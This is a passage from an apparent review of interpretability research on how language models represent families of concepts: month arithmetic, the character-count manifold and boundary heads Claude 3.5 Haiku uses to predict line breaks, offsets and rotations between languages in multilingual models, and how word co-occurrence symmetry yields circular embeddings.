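Arora and colleagues also found that the AB part from questions about hours could replace the one from questions about months. This is consistent with Feucht and colleagues' evidence that different calendar tasks share mechanisms. All seven models represented the offset before the answer, although the change was more gradual in the Gemma models. But the analysis grouped answers by month, so it treated totals of 2 and 14 as the same. It also did not test whether the other six models add in base 10.

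The evidence for base-10 calendar addition comes from one model, Llama-3.1-8B. Other models may also have the representations needed for it. In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, Levy and Geva (2024) found a separate circle for each decimal digit of a number in both Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. No one has tested whether those models use these circles for calendar questions. Feucht and colleagues studied only questions that count forwards, so Llama-3.1-8B may handle "four months before July" or "how many months from July to September" differently.

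## Character counts in a line of text

Llama represents the months on a circle but doesn't seem to add them by rotating it. Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, provides better evidence that a model can compute with the transformation relating a family's members. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Haiku predicts the end of a line in text wrapped at a fixed width, such as source code or archived emails. They found that Haiku represents the number of characters so far in the line as a curve, and that attention heads shift this curve to compare it with a second curve, which represents the line's width.

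### When a line must break

A language model's input doesn't state how many characters each token contains or how wide the lines are. To predict a line break, the model has to count the characters since the last break, infer the line width from earlier lines, and check whether the next word fits in the space left.

The text in the main example wraps at 50 characters. Its last line is "element with atomic number 13, also called", which has 42 characters. Adding a space and "aluminum" would make 51, so the line should break. If the atomic number is 50 instead, the next word is "tin", which fits.

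In a larger test, the researchers removed the line breaks from ordinary prose and rewrapped the text at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, Haiku predicted the breaks with high probability at every width.

### Ten latents on one curve

A linear probe predicted the character count from Haiku's activations after layer 1 with R² = 0.985. This doesn't show that Haiku stores the count along one direction, because a straight line fitted GPT-J's representations of numbers even better, and GPT-J didn't rely on a line alone.

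Gurnee and colleagues looked for the count in a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that covers several layers at once. They found ten latents, out of 10 million, whose activity rose and fell smoothly with the count. One was active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from 45 to 65. The ranges were wider at higher counts. For most counts, two latents were active, and their relative strengths indicated the count more precisely than either range alone.

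The researchers also averaged the layer 2 activations for each count from 1 to 150. Six principal components captured 95% of the variation among these averages. The averages formed a helix-like curve in the first three components and a more complicated twist in the next three. The ten latents alone closely reproduced the curve, with slight kinks near each latent's direction. The latents resemble the ten curve-detecting neurons in InceptionV1, which divide the range of orientations in the same overlapping way.

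### Why the curve ripples

Haiku's curve bends back and forth within six dimensions, which separates neighbouring counts while keeping all the vectors at a similar length. Gurnee and colleagues call these bends ripples. The curve is a compromise between a straight line and a separate perpendicular direction for each count. If 150 counts were stored on a straight line, either neighbouring counts would lie so close together that noise makes them hard to distinguish, or the vectors for high counts would be extremely long. Transformers also rescale their activations between layers, which removes most of the information in a vector's length. Perpendicular directions would solve this, but they would take 150 dimensions.

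A simplified version shows how much the bends help separate neighbouring counts. Suppose the six dimensions contain three circles of equal size, with periods of 150, 75 and 50 characters. Each additional character moves the position on these circles by 2.4°, 4.8° and 7.2° respectively. Neighbouring counts are then about 2.2 times as far apart as they would be on a single circle of period 150 with vectors of the same length.

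The drawback is that some distant counts look more alike than closer ones. In the simplified version, the cosine similarity between two counts falls to −0.44 when they are 30 characters apart, returns to 0 at 50, and falls to −0.33 at 75. Haiku's similarities also fall below zero and rise again, a pattern the researchers call ringing. It is a form of interference, and they think it does little harm because attention strongly favours the highest scores.

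The ripples don't depend on anything specific to text. The researchers simulated 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions. Each point was attracted to its six nearest neighbours on either side and repelled by the rest, and the points settled into a rippled curve. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) derives similar waves from the statistics of words.

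According to *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024), a study of networks trained on nuclear physics, principal components can show waves in any smoothly varying data, even if the data contain no oscillation. A plot that looks like a helix is therefore weak evidence by itself. The evidence for ringing in Haiku is stronger because the ringing also appears in direct comparisons between the vectors for different counts.

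Producing the curve takes several attention heads. In the first layer, each head's output lies almost along a straight line, and only the sum of the outputs is curved. Each head attends to the previous line break for a certain number of tokens, then spreads its attention over recent tokens. This gives a rough character count based on the number of tokens, which the head adjusts for their length. Five heads in the first layer predicted the character count with R² = 0.93, and eleven heads across the first two layers raised this to 0.97.

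### Lining up two curves

Haiku has a second curve for the width of a line, which it stores at the token for the line break. To find out how much space is left, it has to compare a point on one curve with a point on the other. An attention head can do this because it scores every earlier token against the current one:

score = (W_Q x) · (W_K y).

Here x is the activation at the current token, y is the activation at an earlier token, and W_Q and W_K are the head's learned matrices. The higher the score, the more the head copies from the earlier token.

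To see what these matrices do to the curves, Gurnee and colleagues trained a probe for each character count and each line width, then compared the probes' directions. Before they applied the matrices, each count was most similar to the line width of the same value, but the cosine similarity never exceeded about 0.25. After they applied the matrices of one head, the best matches had a similarity close to 1, and each count matched a slightly larger width. The head therefore attends to the previous line break when the current line is almost full. The matrices of a random head in the same layer produced almost none of this pattern.

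The calculation is easiest to follow on a single circle with period T. If the head rotates the count forward by ε characters, then for a count i and a width k the score is proportional to

cos(2π(k − i − ε)/T).

The score is highest when k − i, the number of characters left in the line, equals ε. A head with ε = 5 responds most strongly when five characters are left, whether the line is 40 or 140 characters wide. Adding the same number to i and k leaves the score unchanged, just as the weights between curve detectors depend only on the difference between their orientations.

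If the count were represented in one dimension, the matrices could only rescale the two numbers, so the score would be proportional to i × k. It would keep increasing with the count instead of peaking near the end of the line.

One head isn't enough to measure the remaining space, because its output can be nearly the same with 5 characters left as with 17. Haiku uses several "boundary heads", each with a different shift. One head's output changes most when 0 to 10 or 15 to 20 characters remain, another's when 10 to 20 remain, and a third's when 5 to 15 remain. The sum of their outputs is a curve in a plane, with the possible distances spaced evenly along it.

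In the last step, Haiku compares the remaining space with the length of the next word. Late in the network, it represents these two quantities in nearly perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. The researchers fitted such a boundary to average activations and tested it on real text, where it scored 0.91 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Some of the errors came from Haiku's uncertainty about the next word.

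### Changing the count

The researchers tested whether Haiku uses this curve by removing the curve's subspace from the activations in one early layer. Predictions became much worse when the next token was a line break and changed little otherwise. For comparison, the researchers also removed a random subspace of the same size.

They then changed the count in the aluminum example by subtracting the average activation for 42 characters and adding the average for another count. They made a matching change at the previous token. Changing only the curve's six dimensions altered whether Haiku predicted a line break. The same method worked on the plane that represents the remaining space.

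As with the weekday circle, these interventions are weaker evidence about the shape of the curve. The evidence for the shift comes mainly from the heads' weights and attention. The researchers didn't change a head's shift to check whether the line break moved too.

Some of the counting heads attend to the characters "@@", which mark a position in files that list changes to code. The researchers used this mechanism to predict that "@@" in ordinary prose would draw the heads' attention away from the previous line break. Inserting the characters into the aluminum example, without changing the length of the line, did disrupt the predicted break. The researchers compared 180 two-character insertions. Most had a moderate effect and left the line break as the top prediction, while the few that badly disrupted it were mostly symbols used in code. The more attention an insertion drew away from the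 previous line break, the more it tended to lower the probability of a new one.

### Latents or geometry

Gurnee and colleagues concluded that the latents and the curve describe the same thing. A boundary head can be described as a long list of interactions between latents for the count and latents for the width, or as a shift of one curve along another. They say that a description by latents alone carries a "complexity tax" because it breaks a simple mechanism into many pieces.

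The researchers needed the latents to find the geometry. Their first attempt, which used only probes and patching, failed because they didn't know that the model separates the count from the width, or that it stores the width only at line breaks. They learned both facts from the latents, but many of these looked like vague "newline" latents until the researchers tested them on text with controlled widths.

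Dictionaries of different sizes divided the curve into similar ranges, so the division doesn't seem arbitrary. The latents did split somewhat further, with three covering roughly the same counts but responding differently to the line's width. The researchers regard their geometric account as proof that such a description can exist, not as a general method. It required a quantity they could name and measure, and they call for ways to find such curves automatically.

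### Follow-up work in 2026

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) looked for the curve in models that anyone can download. It appeared in most of them, including Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, but usually in later layers than in Haiku. Three components captured at least 94% of the variation in every model except GPT-2. Size didn't explain which models could predict line breaks. GPT-2 XL predicted 20% of them correctly, while the much smaller Pythia-410m predicted 64%. T-Tech suspects that the training text matters more. The study didn't test whether the models use the curve.

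*A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen, 2026) provides causal evidence for a similar mechanism in a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. When the model wrote sentences with a requested number of words, three attention heads responded more strongly as the end approached. The same heads were active when the model had to infer a length from context, as with a list of random strings of equal length. When the researchers replaced the activations at the closing marks of the first two strings with activations from a prompt with shorter strings, the model predicted that the third string would end near the shorter length.

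In these heads, the current position and the target length also formed two curves with ringing. In two of the three heads, each position best matched the target length equal to it, and the third head responded earlier. Two of the three researchers had also worked on the Haiku study, so this isn't a fully independent replication, but it extends the mechanism to another company's model and to other units of length.

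The most direct test of the helix gave a mixed result. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B to arrange its character counts in a perfect helix, without rewarding it for correct line breaks. The table shows the average number of characters between the predicted break and the correct one.

| What the training targeted | Average error |
|---|---|
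| Nothing (original model) | 13.5 |
| Correct line breaks | 4.6 |
| A perfect helix | 7.3 |
| The plain character count, read by a linear probe | 7.9 |
| A perfect helix in a random subspace | 10.6 |

Training on the helix nearly halved the error, but training on the plain count worked almost as well, so most of the benefit seems to come from a more accurate count rather than the helix itself. Copying the improved helix into the original model reduced the error only to 12.9, so the training must also have changed something outside the helix. The shape mattered more for month questions with totals up to 96, where training on ideal base-10 circles raised accuracy from 36% to 73%, while training on numbers spaced evenly along a line raised it to 61%.

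### A family with two ends

Character counts lie along a line with ends, while the days of the week form a cycle. Adding characters to 150 never leads back to 1, and moving ten characters back from 3 gives −7, which isn't a possible count. A shift along the line therefore applies only to counts where the result is also a possible count, whereas any shift around the week applies to all seven days.

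The ends also make the latents less alike. Evenly spaced points on a circle all have the same surroundings, but Haiku's latents cover wider ranges of character counts later in the line, so ten extra characters make less difference there. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the start of the line anchors the latents.

The boundary heads nevertheless need a single linear map that slides the whole curve along itself. Most rippled curves have no such map, but curves built from waves do, because the map can rotate each wave by its own angle. Haiku's curve is close to one built from waves. Waves explained at most 10% less of its variation than the same number of principal components, even though they don't account for the widening ranges.

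Rotations can thus relate the members of an open-ended family as well as those of a closed one, as long as something keeps the two ends apart. In Llama-3.1-8B, T-Tech found that the curve makes one turn in about 155 characters, so the first and last positions on a 150-character line are only about 13° apart. A third component that grows with the count separates them. The period may partly reflect the range T-Tech measured, since all its lines were 150 characters wide. When Todd and colleagues extended the range to 300 characters, the helix explained only 18% of the variation in the activations, down from 69%, because the curve did not make a second turn in those three dimensions.

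## The same concept in different languages

Weekdays, numbers and character counts have a natural order, and the rules that relate them follow that order. Languages have no natural order, so French doesn't come after English the way Tuesday comes after Monday. A multilingual model could still relate "dog", "chien" and "Hund", the English, French and German words for the same animal, by a simple rule that could also cover thousands of other words. The main candidates for this rule are no change at all, a constant offset and a rotation.

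### Three hypotheses

Let x(c, ℓ) be the activation for concept c in language ℓ, and let μ(c) be a vector that depends only on the concept. Under the offset hypothesis, x(c, ℓ) = μ(c) + v(ℓ), and under the rotation hypothesis, x(c, ℓ) = R(ℓ)μ(c), where the vector v(ℓ) and the rotation R(ℓ) depend only on the language. For example, in the plane, suppose "dog" is at (1, 0) and "cat" is at (0.8, 0.6), and French has either an offset of (0.5, −1) or a rotation of 90°.

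| Hypothesis | Formula | chien | chat | Step from chien to chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared feature | x(c, ℓ) = μ(c) | (1, 0) | (0.8, 0.6) | (−0.2, 0.6) |
| Shared concept plus offset | x(c, ℓ) = μ(c) + v(ℓ) | (1.5, −1) | (1.3, −0.4) | (−0.2, 0.6) |
| Rotated copies | x(c, ℓ) = R(ℓ)μ(c) | (0, 1) | (−0.6, 0.8) | (−0.6, −0.2) |

If one feature serves every language, translating the text leaves that feature's activation unchanged, just as rotating an image leaves a circle detector's response unchanged. Steering along the "dog" direction should then have the same effect in French as in English. The model's whole activation vector can't be the same across languages, because it has to represent which language to write in, but the part that represents the concept could be.

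According to the offset hypothesis, translations share a concept feature, and a separate feature represents the language. The hypothesis predicts that the activations for an English word and its French translation differ by the same vector for every word, so subtracting each language's average activation should bring translations together. The vector from "chien" to "chat" should also equal the vector from "dog" to "cat".

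If each language has a rotated copy of the same set of concept directions, the distances between concepts are the same in every language but the directions differ. Subtracting each language's average would not align translations, and the English direction for "dog" would have to be rotated before it worked in French.

Researchers who fit a rotation usually allow an offset too. The other two hypotheses are then special cases in which the rotation does nothing. A rotation that maps French onto English is therefore evidence for rotated copies only if it fits clearly better than an offset alone.

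### Shared latents for grammar

*Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) tests whether languages share grammatical representations in Llama-3-8B, trained on text that was more than 90% English, and Aya-23-8B, designed for 23 languages. The researchers trained a separate probe in each language to detect each grammatical property, such as tense, number or gender. They also trained a sparse autoencoder on each model's middle layer and estimated how much each latent affected each probe.

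They then compared the 32 most influential latents for the same property in different languages and found overlaps as high as 50%. One latent was among the most influential for gender in all 15 languages that mark it. Different properties overlapped less, sharing an average of 13.9% of their multilingual latents, although singular and masculine shared 40.6%. Many languages mark those two with the same word form, so some overlap is natural.

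To test how much the probes relied on shared latents, the researchers removed every latent that was influential in at least two languages. In Llama, the probes' average performance fell to 61%, near chance. Influence in two languages is a weak criterion for calling a latent multilingual, but removing only the most widely shared quarter lowered performance almost as much, to 64%. The probes therefore relied mostly on a small set of latents shared by many languages.

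Brinkmann and colleagues tested whether the model itself uses these latents by steering Llama while it translated between English, French, German and Turkish. Changing one latent often altered the tense, number or gender of the translation, usually without affecting the other properties, but for some properties one latent wasn't enough. The researchers also had to tune the steering strength for each property and language, and extreme values sometimes produced nonsense.

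The autoencoders were trained mostly on English text, so they could have few latents for the grammar of other languages, which may exaggerate the overlap. The researchers did check that the autoencoders reconstructed activations from other languages well.

Anthropic found similar sharing for word meanings in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When researchers asked for the opposite of "small" in several languages, the same core features for smallness and for opposites were active each time. Together they activated a feature for largeness, which the model then expressed in the language of the question. The proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Haiku as in a smaller model, so sharing seems to grow with scale.

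In Haiku, the features shared across languages connect more directly to English output words than to words in other languages. Output in other languages relies more on features for producing a particular word in a particular language.

These results are evidence against large rotations between languages inside one model. A latent has a fixed direction, so it would respond only weakly to a copy of the concept that had a very different direction. The results don't distinguish between the sharing and offset hypotheses, because both give every language the same concept direction.

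### A constant offset for each language

Mathewson (2026), in *Universal Conceptual Structure in Neural Translation*, tested for offsets in a 600-million-parameter version of NLLB-200, Meta's translation model. The study used 101 basic concepts, such as "water", "dog" and "night", in 135 languages. It recorded the activation for every word at the end of the encoder, the half of the model that reads the source text, and split each activation into four parts:

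x(c, ℓ) = m + μ(c) + v(ℓ) + ε(c, ℓ).

Here m is the average of all the activations, μ(c) is the concept's average difference from m, and v(ℓ) is the language's. The remainder ε(c, ℓ) is whatever a constant offset can't explain. Any table of vectors can be split this way, so the evidence for offsets has to come from the size of the remainder and the effect of removing v(ℓ).

Mathewson measured this by dividing the average distance between different concepts by the average distance between translations of the same concept. Shuffling the concepts within each language gave a ratio of 1.01. The table shows the results for words alone and for the same words in an English sentence, "I saw a … near the river."

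| | Concept | Language | Remainder | Ratio before removing v(ℓ) | Ratio after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word alone | 44.7% | 25.7% | 29.6% | 1.15 | 2.46 |
| Word in an English sentence | 64.4% | 3.8% | 31.8% | 2.25 | 2.69 |

For words on their own, the raw activations hardly grouped by concept. Subtracting each language's average more than doubled the ratio. Subtracting one average for all languages raised it only to 1.76, so much of the gain depends on using a separate offset for each language. The ratio rose to 2.60 when Mathewson compared only translations written in different scripts, so shared spellings don't explain the result.

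The English sentence removed most of the language offset before any subtraction, presumably because it gave every word the same English context. It hardly changed the remainder, so nearly a third of the variation depends on the particular combination of word and language.

Some of the remainder is systematic. When one word of a related pair was away from its expected position in a language, the other tended to be shifted in a similar direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.17 compared with about zero for unrelated pairs. A small rotation or words whose meanings only partly match could cause this. Partly matching meanings also fit the differences between concepts. Words for people and nature were the most alike across languages, while pronouns and words like "this" were the least alike. Languages differ in whether "we" includes the listener, for example, so its translations don't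 express exactly the same concept.

NLLB-200 was trained to translate, which directly rewards a shared representation, so its offsets may be unusually clean. *When Language Representations Interact* (Marinov, Sharma et al., 2026) looked for such offsets in three general language models: Qwen3-4B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. The researchers used the vectors with which a model scores possible output words. For each of 28 language pairs, they averaged the vector differences between translated words and tested whether this average predicted the difference for a word they had left out. It usually did, although the signal was weaker for closely related languages such as Dutch and Swedish.

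After correcting for correlations in the vocabulary, the researchers found that the directions for different language pairs were mostly close to perpendicular. The exceptions tended to involve related languages. Adding a direction to an activation shifted the scores for the next word but gave only limited control over the language of longer text. An average difference between words can therefore be real but not enough to change the language the model writes in.

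Marinov and colleagues also found that the four Germanic languages they studied formed a simplex, which for four points is a tetrahedron. This is weak evidence of structure, since any four points that don't lie in one plane form a tetrahedron. Their finding that similar languages lay closer together is more informative, because it could have turned out to be false.

### Whether language and concept stay separate

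An offset would be especially convenient if concepts and languages used separate dimensions. Bafna, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *There Is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality for Embedding Space Structure*, worked out how many dimensions this arrangement needs. They gave each concept a vector z of length 1 and each language a vector u of length r, placed the two in perpendicular subspaces, and rescaled the result to length 1. The cosine similarity between concept c in language ℓ and concept d in language m is then

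(z_c · z_d + u_ℓ · u_m) / (1 + r²).

Within one language, the second term is always r², so the similarities between concepts have the same order in every language. A concept is also closer to its translation than to any different concept, provided the language vectors are similar enough. These vectors must be distinct but can point in similar directions, and the number of such vectors that fit in a space grows exponentially with its number of dimensions. Bafna and colleagues proved that the number of extra dimensions needed therefore grows logarithmically with the number of languages, and that 30 are enough for 7,000 languages.

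The small four-layer encoders they trained on up to 100 languages did not use this arrangement. The subspaces for concepts and languages overlapped heavily, even when adding languages had not made the representations worse. In one of these cases, information about language took up as much as half of the available dimensions.

This seems to conflict with Mathewson's finding that the language offsets in NLLB-200 were compact, with an effective dimension of about 13 compared with 39 for concepts. Different measurement methods probably explain part of the difference. Mathewson averaged over concepts before measuring the offsets. Bafna and colleagues used the separate difference between every pair of translations, so anything specific to one word in one language counted towards the language subspace. Their encoders were also much smaller and were not trained on a translation task that would encourage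 sharing between languages.

Subtracting a language's average vector loses no information, because the vector can be added back. Deleting the whole language subspace is irreversible, and it would also delete part of the concept if the language and concept subspaces overlap.

### Rotations between separately trained models

The standard way to fit a rotation is Procrustes alignment. It starts with activations for the same sentences in two languages. Row i of a matrix X holds the activation for sentence i in one language, and row i of Y holds the activation for its translation. The method finds the matrix W that minimises

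‖XW − Y‖², with WᵀW = I.

The condition restricts W to rotations and reflections, which preserve all lengths and angles. The best W is UVᵀ, where UΣVᵀ is the singular value decomposition of XᵀY.

A rotation between languages is more complex than the rule for a weekday circle. In a space of 4,096 dimensions it has more than eight million free parameters, so the evidence for it has to come from sentences that weren't used to fit it.

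Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, applied the method to models each trained on a single language. Their main experiments used nine small models from the Goldfish family, which have the same design but separate vocabularies, training texts and weights. For each pair of languages, they fitted a rotation to about 4,000 translated sentences. They then checked, on about 1,000 new sentences, whether each rotated activation was closest to the activation of its translation. The table gives averages for the final layer.

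| Map between the models | Correct translation found | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | 2.258 |
| Rotation | 88.7% | 0.689 |
| Any linear map plus a constant | 81.4% | 0.439 |
| Small neural network | 80.9% | 0.456 |

The more flexible maps came closer to the target activations but yielded fewer translations. Zhou and colleagues suggest this is because the search compares angles, which a rotation preserves and the other maps can distort.

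They also tested whether one model could use another's activations. They ran the English model on a prompt such as "The capital of France is", rotated its activation at the country's name, and patched it into a German prompt about a different country. If the transfer worked, the probability of "Paris" would rise. Across five target languages, it worked in 66–85% of cases, compared with 76–98% when the patch came from the target model itself. Random activations worked about half the time, as expected by chance, and unrotated ones succeeded less often.

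Any rise in probability counted as a success, even if the answer did not change. The researchers also chose the starting layer for each language partly to give the best result. The transfer is still notable because they fitted the rotation to whole sentences, then applied it unchanged to a single word in a different task.

None of this shows that a multilingual model contains rotated copies. Because the residual stream has no privileged basis, each training run produces its own coordinates, so even two English models trained from different random starting points would generally need a rotation to align them. The 0.2% success rate without a rotation is close to chance, and it reflects these unrelated coordinates more than any difference between English and French.

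A single model processes every language with the same weights, so if its French concepts were rotated relative to its English ones, the rotation would be a property of the model, not of someone's choice of coordinates. Zhou and colleagues' result is instead evidence that texts in different languages lead models to similar arrangements of concepts, even when the models share no training. The match was closer for related languages and for models with more training data.

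### Rotations inside one model

Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Fact-Checking*, fitted rotations within a single model. They asked eight models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, to judge 1,500 claims as true or false in eight languages. They scored each model by how often it rated a true claim above a false one, where 0.5 is chance. The average was 0.870 in English and 0.823 in the other languages. The lowest score was 0.523, for Llama-3B in Arabic.

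The models seemed to have more information than their answers showed. Probes trained separately in each language scored 0.910 on average outside English and 0.935 in English. The researchers therefore tried moving the activations towards their English counterparts with

h → (h − a)R + b,

where a is the average activation in the other language, b is the average in English, and R is the Procrustes rotation. They fitted R on half of the claims, applied it at the answer position in up to three layers, and tested it on the other half. The score outside English rose to 0.859, and Llama-3B's score in Arabic rose to 0.841.

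Shifting between the two averages without rotating achieved 43% of the gain, while the rotation alone achieved 74%, which suggests that the relationship is more than a constant offset. The controls also support the rotation hypothesis. In one comparison, the unmodified models averaged 0.820 and the full method averaged 0.853. Fitting the rotation to mismatched claims gave 0.621, and a random rotation gave 0.658. A linear map without the rotation constraint gave 0.786, which was also worse than leaving the models unmodified.

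The size of the rotation between languages is less clear. The models have at least 3,072 dimensions and the researchers fitted R to only 750 claims, so many different rotations fit equally well. For Llama-3B, they compared their rotation with the equally well-fitting one that changes the activations least. On a scale where no rotation scores 0 and a random one about 78, their rotation scored 76.5 and the minimal one 38.7. Accuracy was practically the same with both, so much of the apparent rotation was arbitrary.

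Some of the rest may be noise. Activations for two English paraphrases would differ too, and fitting hundreds of directions to 750 noisy pairs would produce some rotation even if the languages shared all their directions. Ahmad and colleagues checked that mapping English onto itself changed nothing, but the two sets of activations in that test were identical, so mapping between English paraphrases would be a more demanding control.

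The experiment also concerns a true-or-false judgment rather than a concept such as "dog". The researchers changed the activation just before the model answered "TRUE" or "FALSE", so the rotation could correct how a language connects to those English answer words. They don't know what causes the mismatch. The mismatch mattered most in the two smallest models, which scored 0.116 and 0.130 lower outside English. In the other six, the gap was at most 0.04, so a rotation had much less to correct.

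### Latents for single languages

If models share concepts but keep track of language, some latents should respond to one language whatever the text is about. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues, 2025) found 540 such latents among about two million in Llama 3.2 1B. Each was active in at least 98% of the examples in its language and on more than 10% of the tokens. None of the other 14 languages activated it even half as often.

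Suppressing these latents made the model worse at predicting text in their language but had relatively little effect on other languages. Activating them could shift the model's output into that language. Counting which ones were active identified the language of a text about as well as fastText, a standard language identification tool.

A group of latents active throughout French text adds roughly the same vector to much of it, which is close to what the offset hypothesis describes. But the number 540 doesn't indicate how many concepts have separate copies, because the search kept only latents active in almost all text in a language. It would have missed a latent for "chien" that had no connection to "dog".

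### From the edges to the middle

The balance between shared and separate representations changes with depth. Tezuka and Inoue (2025), in *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis*, gave Llama-3-8B the same thousand questions in English, Dutch, Italian, Japanese and Korean, and plotted the activations at each layer. The languages began in separate regions, moved together towards the middle layers, and separated again near the end. Dutch and Italian stayed close to English throughout, while Japanese and Korean never fully merged with it, even in the middle layers.

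Tezuka and Inoue compared which sentences were neighbours in each language, because overlap in a plot could mean only that the languages occupy the same general region. Agreement with English was also highest in the middle layers by this measure. Rotating one language as a whole would not change the result, so it is evidence that meanings are arranged similarly across languages, while the plots are evidence that these arrangements are close together.

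The researchers then looked for neurons that move activations between the regions. They ranked neurons in the first 20 layers by how far each pushed an activation towards the midpoint between English and the other language. Switching off the top 1,000, about 0.2% of all neurons, removed much of the difference in similarity between translated and unrelated sentences. Switching off 1,000 random neurons from the same layers had almost no effect. Switching off the top-ranked neurons had a weaker effect for Dutch and Italian, which start close to English. Neurons that push activations back towards a particular language were mostly in the final layer.

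This sequence makes sense for a model that reads and writes in the same language, because its first layers receive tokens that belong largely to one language and its last layers have to produce tokens from one. NLLB-200's encoder only has to read, because a separate decoder writes the translation. This would explain why the encoder's activations for the same concept in different languages became more alike almost to the end. Their average similarity rose from 0.35 in the first of its 12 layers to 0.86 in the eleventh, then fell to 0.80 in the last. This drop came mainly from pronouns and verbs, whose grammar the decoder needs.

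The latents in Llama 3.2 1B fit only part of this sequence. Those shared by nine or more languages were mostly in the early to middle layers. Those for single languages were mostly in the middle to late layers, with no similar group in the first layers. One possible reason is that Andrylie and colleagues studied the outputs of the MLPs, which contain what each layer adds. The token embeddings already contain the language of the input, so the early layers need to add little information about it.

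### Where each hypothesis fits

The offset hypothesis is the best general description of the middle of a multilingual model. It allows for both grammatical latents shared by many languages and latents that mark a single language. Mathewson's subtraction also brings translations together, as the hypothesis predicts. The hypothesis is an approximation, since nearly a third of the variation in NLLB-200 depended on the particular combination of word and language. Strict sharing is better supported for individual features, such as the one for largeness in Claude 3.5 Haiku, than for whole activations.

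No single rule is enough near the output, because the model has to produce particular words there. Rotations are necessary between separately trained models, and they may also help to describe smaller models in languages they handle badly. It is unclear whether those smaller models hold a rotated copy of each concept. A direct test would fit an offset and a rotation to the same words at the same middle layer, then compare their predictions for words left out of the fit, using English paraphrases to measure the noise. If the rotation improved on the offset no more between languages than it does between paraphrases, the offset would be enough, and a concept known in a hundred languages would need one feature instead of a hundred.

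## How symmetry in word statistics produces families

Several language models have arranged the months in a circle without being explicitly trained to. The simplest explanation is that the text they learn from already has a cyclic pattern. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) shows that how often two months occur near each other in Wikipedia depends mainly on how far apart they are in the calendar. It also proves that word embeddings trained on text with this property place the months on a circle. Closely related arguments apply to historical years, the offset between king and queen, and the chords in Bach's chorales.

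### From word counts to vectors

Word embeddings such as word2vec and GloVe give each word one vector and learn only from how often pairs of words occur near each other. Let Pᵢ be the probability of word i, and Pᵢⱼ the probability of the pair i and j. Karkada and colleagues counted pairs up to 16 words apart and gave closer pairs more weight. If two words were unrelated, Pᵢⱼ would equal PᵢPⱼ. The normalised co-occurrence matrix M* measures the departure from this:

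M*ᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ).

An entry of M* is 0 if the word pair occurs as often as chance predicts, close to 2 if it occurs far more often, and −2 if it never occurs. M* is close to log(Pᵢⱼ/PᵢPⱼ), an older measure called pointwise mutual information (PMI).

Earlier work by Karkada and others had shown that training word2vec is approximately the same as finding vectors whose dot products match M*. The solution depends on the eigenvectors of M*. An eigenvector is a list of numbers, here one per word, that the matrix only rescales when it multiplies the list, and the scale factor is its eigenvalue. If φμ is the eigenvector with the μ-th largest eigenvalue λμ, then coordinate μ of word i's vector is

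Wᵢμ = √|λμ| · φμ(i).

An embedding with d dimensions keeps only the d leading eigenvectors. With enough dimensions, the dot products between the embeddings of the twelve months reproduce the months' 12-by-12 block of M*, so the eigenvectors of that block determine the shape the months form.

If the entry for two months depends only on the gap s between them, we can write it as C(s). January and February then have the same entry as November and December. Each row of the block is the row above it moved one place to the right, with the last entry coming round to the front. Mathematicians call such a matrix circulant, and its eigenvectors are always waves. To check this, take the wave cos(2πkj/12), which goes round k times a year. Row i of the block turns it into

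Σₛ C(s) cos(2πk(i + s)/12) = cos(2πki/12) · Σₛ C(s) cos(2πks/12).

This is the formula for the cosine of a sum, the same one a model needs to add angles. The sine terms cancel because a gap of s months forward has the same entry as a gap of s months back. This leaves the original wave times a number that doesn't depend on i, so the wave is an eigenvector and the number is its eigenvalue. The sine wave with the same period has the same eigenvalue. Most of the waves therefore come in pairs, and each pair is a Fourier feature.

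### Four seasons

The calculation is easier to follow for a smaller cycle, such as the four seasons. Suppose the entry of M* is 1.3 for a season with itself, 0.1 for neighbouring seasons and −0.7 for opposite ones. Opposite seasons then occur together about half as often as they would by chance.

| | Spring | Summer | Autumn | Winter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 1.3 | 0.1 | −0.7 | 0.1 |
| Summer | 0.1 | 1.3 | 0.1 | −0.7 |
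| Autumn | −0.7 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 0.1 |
| Winter | 0.1 | −0.7 | 0.1 | 1.3 |

If we multiply this table by the list (1, 0, −1, 0), the row for spring gives 1.3 + 0.7 = 2 and the row for summer gives 0.1 − 0.1 = 0. The full result is (2, 0, −2, 0), so this list is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 2. There are four eigenvectors in all.

| Wave | Spring | Summer | Autumn | Winter | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
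| Once a year, cosine | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| Once a year, sine | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 2 |
| Constant | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Twice a year | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0.4 |

We get the coordinates by scaling each wave to length 1 and multiplying it by the square root of its eigenvalue. A two-dimensional embedding keeps only the first two waves, which put spring at (1, 0), summer at (0, 1), autumn at (−1, 0) and winter at (0, −1). The seasons lie on a circle, and moving one season later is a quarter turn around it.

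The constant wave moves all four seasons by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the shape. The last wave raises spring and autumn by 0.32 and lowers summer and winter by 0.32, which bends the circle into a saddle. Researchers have seen the same saddle in plots of the months and call it a "Pringle", after the crisp.

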